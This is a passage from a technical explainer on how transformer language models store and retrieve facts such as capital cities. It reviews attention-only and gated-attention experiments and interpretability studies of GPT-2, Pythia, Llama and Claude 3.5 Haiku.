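Removing the feed-forward layers from a language model removes most of its parameters, so researchers must choose what to hold equal for a fair comparison. Ndubuaku and colleagues compared a 20-layer attention-only model of 24 million parameters with three standard models. All four trained on 105 billion tokens of synthetic questions, worked reasoning and answers.

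| What the standard model has in common with the attention-only one | Layers | Parameters | Lead of the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of layers | 20 | 87 million | 0.470 |
| training compute | 9 | 43 million | 0.263 |
| number of parameters | 4 | 24 million | 0.006 |

The lead is the difference in loss, in nats. A lead of 0.470 means the standard model typically gives the right next token 1.6 times the probability, and a lead of 0.006 means less than 1 percent more. The smallest lead was nearly identical in two pairs of runs. In a third pair, the standard model became unstable near the end of training and fell behind.

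These results help explain why studies disagree about the value of feed-forward layers. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) concludes that the layers bring only marginal gains, which agrees with the comparison at equal parameters but not with the one at equal depth. In the equal-parameter comparison, though, the attention-only model needed about twice as much computation per token.

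Ndubuaku and colleagues argue that the remaining gap is in recall from the weights, but their evidence is mixed. They had predicted that the attention-only model would do worst on memorization exercises, and it didn't. After 105 billion tokens, it was slightly ahead on those and on all other answers, and behind only on the text of the questions. Both models had seen almost all of these documents in training. They then proposed that the model is weak wherever the context helps little, and predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats on ordinary educational web text. The measured gap was 0.040. This supports the revised explanation, although predicting how a question will continue is different from recalling a fact.

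Benchmark results weakly support the same conclusion. On SciQ, which supplies a passage containing the answer, the attention-only model scored 74 percent and the standard model of equal size scored 66 percent. On LAMBADA, where the task is to guess the last word of a passage, the standard model led 13 percent to 11 percent. When both models were trained on web text instead, the attention-only model led 20 percent to 18 percent. The models were too small for a general knowledge test such as MMLU, on which they all scored at chance.

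In standard models, the output matrices of the feed-forward layers used more and more independent directions during most of training, while the query and key matrices changed little after the first quarter. In attention-only models, the output matrices of the attention layers used more independent directions instead. This suggests that these matrices took over some of the information storage, though the measurement doesn't show which facts they hold.

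### Needle

Ndubuaku's company, Cactus Compute, had already released Needle, the model behind the Hacker News discussion. The *Needle* model card lists 26 million parameters in 12 encoder layers, which process the input, and 8 decoder layers, which write the output. The company trained it on 200 billion tokens of text and then on 2 billion tokens of function calls.

In the company's announcement, *Needle*, Ndubuaku describes tool calling as retrieval and assembly. Given the request "What's the weather in San Francisco?" and a description of a tool named get_weather, Needle outputs the tool's name with "San Francisco" as the location. Both are already in the input, so attention can copy them. Ndubuaku reports that Needle beats several models about ten times its size or larger at single function calls, but acknowledges that those models have a wider scope.

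Tool calling is therefore a weak test of recall. Users in the Hacker News discussion told the model "i need to contact my boss i will be late". It set a 20-minute timer for one user and addressed an email to boss@company.com for another, though the request included neither the duration nor the address.

In the same discussion, kgeist reported that a student had removed the feed-forward layers from Qwen, an open language model. The model could still transform text it was given but had lost its knowledge. This is an anecdote without published details. The model had also learned to rely on those layers, so the result is weak evidence of what attention could learn without them.

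According to Cactus Compute's *Needle 2*, the successor, a 45-million-parameter model, has a "Hadamard MLP" in place of each feed-forward layer, built around a fixed matrix that adds no parameters. It also looks up short word sequences in hashed tables, much like the Engram module of Cheng and colleagues.

### Adding nonlinearity to attention

Other researchers keep the feed-forward layers and make attention more nonlinear. Qiu and colleagues start from the fact that a head's value and output matrices act one after the other and so amount to a single linear map. They put a gate between the two:

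gated output = (weighted average of the values) · sigmoid(W_gate·x)

Here x is the normalized vector at the position receiving the information, and each entry of the average has its own gate. This is the same selector as in the previous section, but inside attention instead of a feed-forward layer. A head could fetch all of France's attributes, and the gate could use the relation to let only the capital through.

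In the 15-billion-parameter model, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 58.8 to 60.8 percent. Adding feed-forward experts with twice as many parameters as the gate lowered perplexity only to 5.964 and left the MMLU score almost unchanged. On average, the gates were only 12 percent open, and the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. A head that can close its gate has less need for an idle position such as the first token, which fits the description of heads as switches.

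It is less clear that nonlinearity explains the gain. Placing the gate after the output matrix, where it no longer separates the two maps, barely helped (perplexity 6.017), which is consistent with that explanation. But Qiu and colleagues also tried gates that ignore the input and multiply each entry by a learned constant. The output matrix could absorb these constants, so they add no nonlinearity. They still lowered perplexity to 5.917, about two-fifths of the full improvement. Part of the benefit may therefore come from easier training.

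Karbevski (2026), in *Beyond Linearity in Attention Projections*, changes the queries instead. The usual linear map from x to the query is redundant, because neighbouring matrices can absorb it. Karbevski replaces it with

query = (x + f(x)) / 2

where f is a small two-layer network with about as many parameters as the old matrix. An ordinary match score can already combine information from two positions, since it is a product of a query and a key. A nonlinear query can also combine two pieces of information at the same position, such as a country and a relation that earlier layers have both brought there.

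In a model with about 124 million parameters, this reduced the loss by 2.4 percent, while widening the feed-forward layers to add 12.5 percent more parameters reduced it by only 0.9 percent. Karbevski ran each setting once, at a single scale, and did not test the models on benchmarks. The best nonlinear model also trained at six times the baseline's peak learning rate, after a search that was not done for the baseline. Both studies kept the feed-forward layers, so they cannot show that these changes would replace those layers.

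### Principle or cost

No principle prevents attention from choosing Paris. What it costs depends mainly on where the facts are, as the constructions for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations show:

| Method | Location of the facts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| feed-forward selector, one neuron per bit | subjects' vectors | 192 neurons |
| one head per relation | subjects' vectors | 16 heads in one layer |
| halving the candidates | subjects' vectors | 8 heads over four layers |
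| one neuron per fact, converted to heads | heads' weights | 65,536 heads |

If the subject's vector already contains its attributes, attention can select one with little computation. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads, but its stream has room for only 170 relations if each takes a block of 72 dimensions, so it would run out of dimensions long before it ran out of heads. Attention needs far more computation than feed-forward layers to look up a fact from a pair of words. A model that has both can use its feed-forward layers for the lookup and a later head to fetch the requested attribute.

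## What do trained models do when asked for a capital?

Most experiments on this question between 2022 and 2024 used GPT-2 (2019) or models of similar design, and their results suggested the division of labour just described. Since 2025, researchers have traced how newer models produce capitals, down to single neurons.

These experiments examine different steps. A component may look up Paris, select it from candidates already in the residual stream, or do neither and, for example, only copy the country's name.

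### Damaging and restoring the subject

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching that relies on noise instead of a second prompt. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one clean vector, at one layer and position, and measured how much of the probability returned.

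Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of the 18.6 points. The team also restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately to find out which had put the information there. At that token, feed-forward outputs brought back up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

Another test froze the feed-forward layers at the subject's last token in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so that vector acts through higher feed-forward layers. Freezing attention did not have this effect.

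Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up facts about the subject, and that later attention layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. Their experiment is evidence for the lookup, but it adds noise only to the subject and leaves the relation intact, so it can't show what makes the model answer with France's capital instead of its currency.

They also tried to change single facts, for example to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Their method, ROME, edits the second matrix W of one feed-forward layer. If k is the pattern of neuron activations that the subject produces, and v is the output that would lead to the new answer, the edited matrix is

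W′ = W + (v − W·k)·cᵀ/(cᵀ·k), where c = C⁻¹·k

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together on Wikipedia text, and it keeps the edit from disturbing other facts more than necessary.

On a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. But ordinary training of a single layer achieved 99.6 percent, so success at inserting a fact is weak evidence of where the old one was. Hase and others strengthened this doubt in 2023 by changing facts with edits to layers that tracing had not singled out.

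The tracing results also depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 17 models. Restoring early feed-forward layers again had the largest effect in the GPT and LLaMA families, but restoring early attention layers helped more in models based on Qwen.

The evidence for this exception is mixed. When Choe and colleagues kept those attention layers corrupted and restored the rest, the effect hardly fell, which suggests the layers were not essential. A third test, which set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero, again favoured attention. But the study of athletes' names showed that early attention also brings the parts of a name together. Its large effect in Qwen models may therefore come partly from assembling names rather than from storing facts about them.

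### From a bundle of attributes to one answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined how the requested attribute gets from the subject's vector to the end of the prompt. They tested GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

They first applied the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token and checked how many of the top 50 tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost 50 percent. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Setting the outputs of ten early feed-forward layers to zero reduced the share by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent. So feed-forward layers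 seem to look up many things related to the subject rather than a single answer.

Next, the team blocked attention from the last position to certain words in a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the upper-middle layers of GPT-2 XL lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. The relation thus reaches the last position before the subject does, so it could influence what attention takes from the subject.

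Finally, they applied the unembedding to what each layer of GPT-2 XL wrote at the last position. The model's final answer was the top token for at least one attention layer in 68.2 percent of prompts, and for at least one feed-forward layer in 31.3 percent. When attention wrote the answer, that token ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector.

A jump from 1,000th place to first looks like selection by relation, as with the head that copies a person's birthplace only when the prompt asks for it. But some heads also seem to do part of the lookup. In 30.2 percent of cases where attention wrote the answer, the weights of at least one head linked a subject token's bare embedding to that answer, placing it among the top ten tokens. In GPT-J, the figure was 39.3 percent.

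Such a head may not need the feed-forward layers to supply the fact first. But when Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers subject vectors from early in the network, the answer appeared up to 50 percent less often. These results are consistent with feed-forward layers adding information to the subject vector, and attention layers both selecting from that information and adding facts of their own.

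### From Poland to Warsaw

Feed-forward layers also act at the last position, after attention has brought information there. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used the logit lens to follow this step. Their prompts gave one country and its capital as an example and then asked for another capital. For Poland, the top token in GPT-2 medium was "Poland" from layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The same change from country to capital occurred in models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

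Without the example in the prompt, GPT-2 medium still had "Poland" as its top token in layers 18 to 22, but its final top token was "The".

In the prompt with the example, the feed-forward layer in layer 19 made the change. Merullo and colleagues saved the vector it added and tested whether it would work for other countries. They used nonsense prompts that don't mention capitals, such as "table mug free China", repeated so that the model would predict "China" next. When they replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Polish prompt, "Beijing" became the model's top prediction.

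Over all countries, the intervention raised the correct capital from about tenth place to about third, and the capital came first in 21.3 percent of cases. For US states, the capital rose from about 17th place to fourth. The intervention had no real effect in 37 percent of the country cases, perhaps because the model barely knew the capital. It also sometimes produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J.

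Merullo and colleagues compare the vector to a function, "get capital", that turns any country into its capital. But they added the same vector for every country, so it can't contain each country's answer. A calculation with invented logits shows how it can still work:

| Token | Logit before | Added by the vector | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Beijing | 7 | 5 | **12** |
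| Poland | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Warsaw | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The vector selects by relation, moving Beijing ahead of China. Beijing ranks above Warsaw only because the China direction in the stream had already put it ahead. In the formula for sums, the vector is the relation's contribution g, and the stream supplies the subject's contribution f. This additive recall doesn't require a separate neuron for each capital.

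Removing feed-forward layers showed that they matter most when the answer is missing from the prompt. Merullo and colleagues removed the top 24 feed-forward layers from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM and gave it a task about the colours of objects. Accuracy fell by 73 percentage points, to 1 percent, when the model had to capitalise a colour word that was lowercase in the prompt. It fell by only 17 points when the model could copy the word unchanged. When the task was to name capital cities, removing the layers also did much less harm if the prompt had already stated the answer. This supports a role for these layers in recall, but removing so many at once does not separate lookup from selection.

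### Head L9H8 in GPT-2 small

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, offered a more detailed account of the same change from country to capital. Their main model was GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They combined 15 countries with 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", to make 225 prompts. Under the logit lens, the country became prominent at the last position in layer 9, and the capital overtook it in layer 10. (Layers and heads are numbered from zero.)

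To find out which heads mattered, the researchers replaced each head's output with an average over prompts about different countries, which removed the identity of the country. They measured only the direct effect on the final vector. Head 8 in layer 9 (L9H8) and head 0 in layer 10 (L10H0) stood out as helping the right answer.

Attention heads L9H8 and L10H0 both attend mostly to the country and copy its name to the last position. The more attention a head gave to the country, the more strongly its output pointed towards the country's token, with a correlation of 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0.

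As well as copying, L9H8 looks up capitals using its attention weights, much like the heads that Geva and colleagues found. When Lv and colleagues passed the vector at the country's position through the head's value and output matrices, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. The matrices turned even the bare embeddings of some countries into their capitals. L9H8 was inactive when the prompts asked which company had developed a product, whereas L10H0 was active in both tasks.

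*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) tested the role of L9H8 differently, by replacing a component's output at the last position with its output from another prompt. The study measured the average squared change in the right answer's lead over a wrong one, divided by twice the lead's normal variance. For the attention layer containing L9H8, the result was 0.067 when the other prompt had a different subject and relation, but 0.014 when it had the same subject. So the information this layer carries depends mainly on the subject. An analysis of single heads pointed to L9H8.

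The first feed-forward layer showed the opposite pattern. The effect fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the other prompt shared the same relation, but only to 0.172 when it shared the same subject. Early in the network, the vector at the last position consists largely of that position's own word, so this layer may be responding to the wording of the question. Its effect came mainly through later layers. After such a swap, restoring the late attention and feed-forward outputs to their normal values removed 82 percent of the effect. The late feed-forward layers accounted for 57 percentage points of this on their own, and attention for 17. This fits the idea that late feed-forward layers use the relation to turn "France" into "Paris", though the prompts covered many relations besides capitals.

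### A regression on the feed-forward layers

Lv and colleagues then asked what the feed-forward layers do with the output of these heads. They approximated each layer's output m as a weighted sum of the 12 head outputs aₕ in the same layer, the incoming stream x and a constant vector b:

m ≈ b + w₀·a₀ + w₁·a₁ + … + w₁₁·a₁₁ + wₓ·x

Each weight is a single number and, like b, is the same for all prompts. In layer 9, L9H8 had the largest weight, and only two other weights were positive. Lv and colleagues infer that the feed-forward layer makes the country stand out by amplifying L9H8.

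However, the weight for L9H8 is only 0.08, which would add 0.4 to the logit of "France" if the head had raised it by 5 points. The effect on other heads is stronger. A weight of −0.64 for head 11 would cancel almost two-thirds of what that head wrote. The weights are therefore better described as partly erasing the output of some heads than as amplifying L9H8's. They also come from a fit, not from an experiment that changed L9H8's output and observed how the feed-forward layer responded.

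Layer 10 is more puzzling. The capital overtakes the country just after this layer's feed-forward step, yet the step's output has a cosine similarity of only 0.048 with the country's unembedding row and 0.034 with the capital's. Two random vectors with 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 in absolute value, so both values are close to chance.

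Small cosines don't rule out an effect, because a long vector can shift logits even at an unfavourable angle, and the softmax exaggerates small shifts. What matters is the difference between the two logits. Lv and colleagues therefore looked only at the part of each vector that lies in the plane of the two unembedding rows, and compared it with the direction from country to capital, Paris minus France:

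| Vector in layer 10 | Cosine with "capital minus country" within the plane | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| whole feed-forward output m | 0.361 | 69° |
| fitted constant b | 0.946 | 19° |

They conclude that b pushes the stream from the country towards the capital, which completes the "get capital" function. The cosine of 0.946, an angle of about 19 degrees, is weaker evidence in a plane than it would be in a space with more dimensions. In a plane, a random direction would come within 19 degrees of the target about one time in ten, and within 69 degrees 38 percent of the time. The 15 countries are also not 15 independent tests, because b is the same for all of them and the directions from countries to capitals tend to be similar.

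The cosine was almost the same, at 0.944, when the country came first, as in "France's capital is". It was lower in GPT-2 large (0.821), in GPT-2 medium (0.661), and for products and their developers in GPT-2 small (0.635). For each of the two larger models, Lv and colleagues chose the layer partly because its constant aligned best, which makes a high value easier to obtain.

The model adds the layer's output m to the stream, not the constant b, and m has a cosine of only 0.361. The other terms in the regression, or its errors, must therefore offset much of the push from b.

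Even if the interpretation is right, b cannot look up Paris, because it changes the gap between Paris and Tokyo by the same amount whether the prompt names France or Japan. Like the vector from the Polish prompt, it can only select by relation. The information that favours Paris over Tokyo has to come from elsewhere, such as L9H8.

One check on the regression supports this additive picture. Lv and colleagues replaced the feed-forward outputs in each layer with their fitted versions and ran the model again. The average logit of the right capital was 13.08 in one version and 13.15 in the other, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two output distributions was 0.21. If constants and fixed weights can keep the capital's logit this high, most of the information about the particular capital was probably already in the terms being added. But similar averages can hide errors for single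 countries, and the prompts differ so little that a constant should fit them unusually well.

GPT-2 small is also a weak example of successful recall, because it gave the right capital an average probability of only 5.5 percent and often ranked a safe continuation such as "not" higher. Lv and colleagues traced part of the problem to the last layer, where attention heads add common words and the feed-forward layer pushes the stream towards an average token. Counteracting both effects raised the right capital's average probability to 25.9 percent.

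### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

A neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Few of its 30 million units, called features, are active at once, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. The team calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer, and grouped similar features by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features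 raise the logit of "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin" features. The graph also has a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its main steps in the original model:

| Intervention | Effect on other features | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes | another state's capital |
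| suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" hardly changes | |
| suppress "say a capital" | | something other than a capital |
| replace "Texas" with "California" | | Sacramento |

The model thus represents the subject and the relation separately, and changing one leaves the other largely intact. The "say a capital" features select tokens by relation only. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes one such feature, from a graph of nearly the same prompt, that promotes tokens including Washington, Beijing and Canberra.

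The "say Austin" features are the best candidates for lookup, since they receive input from both sides and promote one city. But the interventions don't show whether these features need both inputs, like the France neuron, or only add them, because suppressing either input would weaken the features in both cases. Lindsey and colleagues also pushed features to negative multiples of their normal values, which could turn off even a feature that only adds its inputs. A better test would activate each input alone.

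The substitute model also takes the attention layers' weights from the original model and treats them as fixed. If a head selects an attribute by attending to the subject only for certain relations, the graph can show what the head copied but not why it attended there. The transcoder also reproduces the feed-forward layers imperfectly, so the graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret.

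The intervention procedure holds features in earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees part of the predicted effect on those features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's answer to be the best evidence. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Single neurons in Llama

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found highly similar circuits for getting from a country to its capital and from a capital to its country. If a model stored each fact in its own neuron, it would need different neurons for France to Paris and Paris to France. The finding doesn't rule out such separate neurons, because the paper compared attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, and one layer can contain both kinds of neuron.

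In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like the one about Dallas and estimated each neuron's contribution to the five highest logits. They also treated attention weights as fixed, but needed no transcoder. For Dallas, 257 neurons passed their threshold for contribution. They selected 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the six groups "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model.

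The team then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing "Texas" made the model answer with the capital of a different state.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23 belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its automatic description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled this neuron alone by factors from 0 to 2. Surprisingly, this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

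This result is strong evidence that single neurons can help select by relation. The effect also resembles the reverse of the change from "Poland" to "Warsaw", since the model keeps the subject but no longer converts it into a capital. But a neuron that works the same way for many states cannot distinguish Austin from Sacramento.

The evidence for neurons that do so is thinner. The "say Austin" group contains three neurons in the last two layers, one of which has the description "words ending in 'un'". Such neurons may help to produce the word once the model has selected it, but they do not appear to store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

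A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives similar evidence. It automated the grouping of neurons and used language models to describe the groups. A second language model then predicted from each description which words activate the group and which answers it promotes. For "Texas", the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured inputs and 0.997 with the measured outputs. For "say Austin", the correlations were 0.44 and 0.60, the lowest of the eight groups. The neurons for the subject are therefore much easier to describe than those that combine subject and relation.

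### Swapping capitals across fifty states

A result from a single prompt about Dallas might not hold for other prompts, so Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, extended the swap test to all 50 US states in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller open model with a public transcoder. They grouped features automatically by checking when each was active in a few related prompts. Then they suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states.

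The answer changed to the intended capital in 72.8 percent of pairs. Intervening on the same number of random features from the same layers produced this change in 0.7 percent of pairs, and intervening on the features with the most influence on the answer, regardless of their labels, produced it in 4.2 percent. Attention weights could change during these interventions, so the result does not depend on holding them fixed.

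The figure of 72.8 percent counts a pair as a success if any of several attempts worked. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the features for the city, the state and the capital, and searched for a suitable strength. They ran a similar search with the random features, so the comparison is fair. But some combinations include features that promote the new capital directly. A success with one of those shows that features for Austin make the model output "Austin", not that the model looked up the capital of Texas.

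Their graph for Dallas is also incomplete. The method grouped 458 of the graph's 1,182 features, and only 53 percent of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through these groups.

The swaps rarely worked for some target states, including Nevada, Maine, Vermont and Alaska. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the model learned these capitals poorly, since it often fails to rank them first even without any intervention. Similarly, the vector transplanted from the Polish prompt could elicit a capital only if the model already associated that city with the country.

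## How do trained models separate the right answer from its rivals?

A model's top prediction is "Paris" only if the logit for "Paris" is higher than all the others. The model can raise the right answer's logit or lower the wrong ones. Researchers can't tell which happened from the output probabilities alone, because adding 3 to the logit for "Paris" gives the same probabilities as subtracting 3 from every other logit. They have to measure what each component writes to the residual stream.

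The same question can have different right answers under different conditions. For example, the club a footballer played for may depend on the year. The model then has to choose the answer that fits the condition stated in the prompt.

There is evidence for raising, lowering and conditional choice in trained models, but the direct evidence about capitals mostly concerns raising.

### Adding support from several components

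Chughtai and colleagues studied how Pythia-2.8B completes 106 prompts, such as "Fact: England has the capital city of", which they wrote to cover ten relations. They kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, and it usually came first. For each prompt, they also listed other attributes of the subject, such as "English", and other answers to the same relation, such as "Dublin".

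They then measured what each attention head adds directly to the logits. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its contribution to a token's logit splits into one term per position:

contribution of position j = aⱼ·(u·W_O·vⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ is the value vector, and u is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The team added up the terms from the subject's tokens and, separately, those from the relation's tokens, then averaged each sum over all prompts with the same relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject's average was more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

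| Component | What it mainly raises | Share of the right answer's logit | Typical probability of the right capital without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| subject heads | attributes of the subject | 18% | 9% |
| relation heads | many answers to the relation | 24% | 1.3% |
| mixed heads | both | 27% | 7% |
| feed-forward layers | many answers to the relation | 30% | 1.1% |

The shares cover all ten relations and leave out several components that lower the right answer's score. The probabilities correspond to the average losses for capitals, and the intact model's probability is 24 percent. To obtain these probabilities, the team removed only a component's direct contribution to the logits. Later layers still received the component's output, so their own outputs did not change to compensate.

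Feed-forward layers have the largest share, but this overstates their role in choosing London over other capitals. For the prompt about England, their combined output at the last position favoured Budapest, Oslo and Birmingham, and London was not among the top 50 tokens. Their output favoured much the same cities for other countries. These layers therefore help rank cities above other kinds of words, which is presumably why removing them does so much damage, but they don't rank London above Oslo.

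Relation heads behave similarly. The strongest one for the England prompt raised "city" and "cities" most, and London ranked eighth. For sports and countries, Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with the same heads' outputs for a different subject. On average, this did not reduce the probability of the right answer, although for countries it slightly reduced the answer's lead over the other subject's country.

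Selection by subject thus comes mainly from subject heads and mixed heads. For example, a mixed head in layer 22 combines support from the relation and the subject in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Through this head, the relation contributes 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". Michael Jordan's name adds 0.40 to "basketball", more than to any other token. This brings the total for "basketball" to 1.43, above the 1.35 for "games".

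The two parts are not fully independent, because the relation words come after the subject and may already contain information about it. The team tested this in 18 combinations of mixed heads and prompts by blocking attention from the earlier relation words to the subject. The right answer then ranked lower in the relation's part in 11 combinations, higher in three and the same in four.

This effect was more important in the larger Pythia-6.9B. One relation head raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it attended only to the relation. When the team blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head raised the scores of the same sports for every player. An earlier head had apparently copied facts about the player to the word "sport". Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits, so their percentages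 for Pythia-2.8B may not apply to current models.

### Attributes that the prompt did not ask for

If subject and relation contribute separately, subject heads should also supply attributes that are irrelevant to the question, and Chughtai and colleagues found that they do. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised the score of "basketball". For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the model's top three tokens were "France", the right answer, then "Belgium", which fits only the relation, and "Paris", which fits only the subject.

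The team found only a handful of subject heads that take the relation into account, all for attributes related to countries. One in layer 17 attends more to the subject if the prompt asks for a country or city. These heads matter for capitals, but the team considered them relatively unimportant for their prompts as a whole.

In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) found partial support for the additive account in GPT-2 XL. They trained a second language model to take a head's output and generate other texts that would produce nearly the same output. If these texts all have Czech subjects but different relations, for example, the output encodes "Czech" but not the relation.

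They applied this method to 25 important heads in the upper half of the network. Six almost always carried only the relation, and five carried only information about the subject. The other 14 carried either or both, depending on the prompt. The information a head took from the subject did not seem to depend on the question. One head's output encoded "soccer" when the prompt was about a player's sport, and it was nearly the same for a text about the language a player speaks. Another head's output encoded a connection with audio when the prompt was about who owned a product.

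This seems to conflict with the finding by Geva, Bastings and colleagues that whole attention layers often write the requested attribute. Huang and colleagues point out that both can be true. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the requested attribute can be the strongest in the sum even if no single head selects it.

Their evidence has two weaknesses. They relaxed their criterion for similarity from a cosine distance of 0.1 to 0.25 because the second model generated too few texts with very similar outputs. This looser criterion could hide a weak influence of the relation. They also examined only 25 of the model's 1,200 heads, and warn against drawing strong conclusions about other heads or models.

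### Lowering answers that the prompt already contains

The clearest evidence for suppression comes from lists. A model that has to name three Chinese cities and has already written "Beijing" must avoid writing it again. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studied such lists of a country's cities, an artist's songs and an actor's films in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama named three correct cities for 122 of the 168 countries and Mistral for 116, and the analysis covers only these correct lists.

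They applied the unembedding to what attention and feed-forward layers wrote at the last position. Averaged over models and topics, the process had four stages:

1. In the middle layers, attention raises the subject, such as "China".
2. From the middle layers on, feed-forward layers raise all three answers, including those already on the list.
3. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowers the answers already given, and feed-forward layers lower them too.
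4. In the final layers, both raise the answers again, especially the new ones.

The model therefore does not leave out Beijing when it recalls Chinese cities. It recalls Beijing along with the others and lowers it afterwards.

To find out what triggers the suppression, Yan and Jia isolated the part of attention's output that came from the earlier answer. When that answer was "Beijing", this part lowered the logit of "Beijing" in late layers. They then blocked attention from the last position to the earlier answer and compared the feed-forward outputs with and without the block. Access to "Beijing" made the late feed-forward layers lower its logit further and raise the logits of cities not yet on the list.

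This suppression depends on attention reading a token in the prompt. "The capital of France is" doesn't contain "Tokyo", so the experiment doesn't show that a model lowers "Tokyo" when the question is about France. The result may be more relevant to "France", because late attention layers in the same experiments also lowered the subject, and feed-forward layers strengthened the effect. A similar effect could help a capital overtake its country, as "Warsaw" overtook "Poland" in GPT-2 medium.

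Yan and Jia used only one prompt template for each model and topic. They could not distinguish recalling an answer from amplifying one already in the stream. They also did not find separate groups of heads for raising and lowering these tokens, since heads that often raised one of them also tended to lower one often.

Other studies of suppression have the same dependence on the prompt:

- *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced heads that lower a repeated name in three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. In each model, the most important of these heads attended strongly to the name's second occurrence and reduced its logit directly, by between 2.1 and 7.3.
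- *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined neurons in the OPT models that respond to particular tokens. More than 80 percent of them wrote against the token that had activated them.
- *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) looked at heads that seem to favour a true answer over a false one stated in the prompt. It suggests that such heads may lower any answer the prompt contains, whether true or false.

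A wrong capital can appear in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on questions where the prompt suggested one answer and the model's memory another. For capitals, the logit lens showed the model's preference mainly in late layers. Yan and Jia found suppression in late layers too, but a logit lens doesn't show whether the preferred answer's score rose or the other's fell. Changing only the wording of the question could change how often a model gave the memorized answer by up to 95 percentage points.

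### Suppression neurons

A neuron could lower Tokyo's logit even if the word does not appear in the prompt. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) searched for neurons that raise or lower particular sets of tokens by computing the cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and every token's unembedding row. The similarity is close to zero for most tokens. A prediction neuron has strongly positive values for a small set of tokens, such as all years, while a suppression neuron has strongly negative values for a small set.

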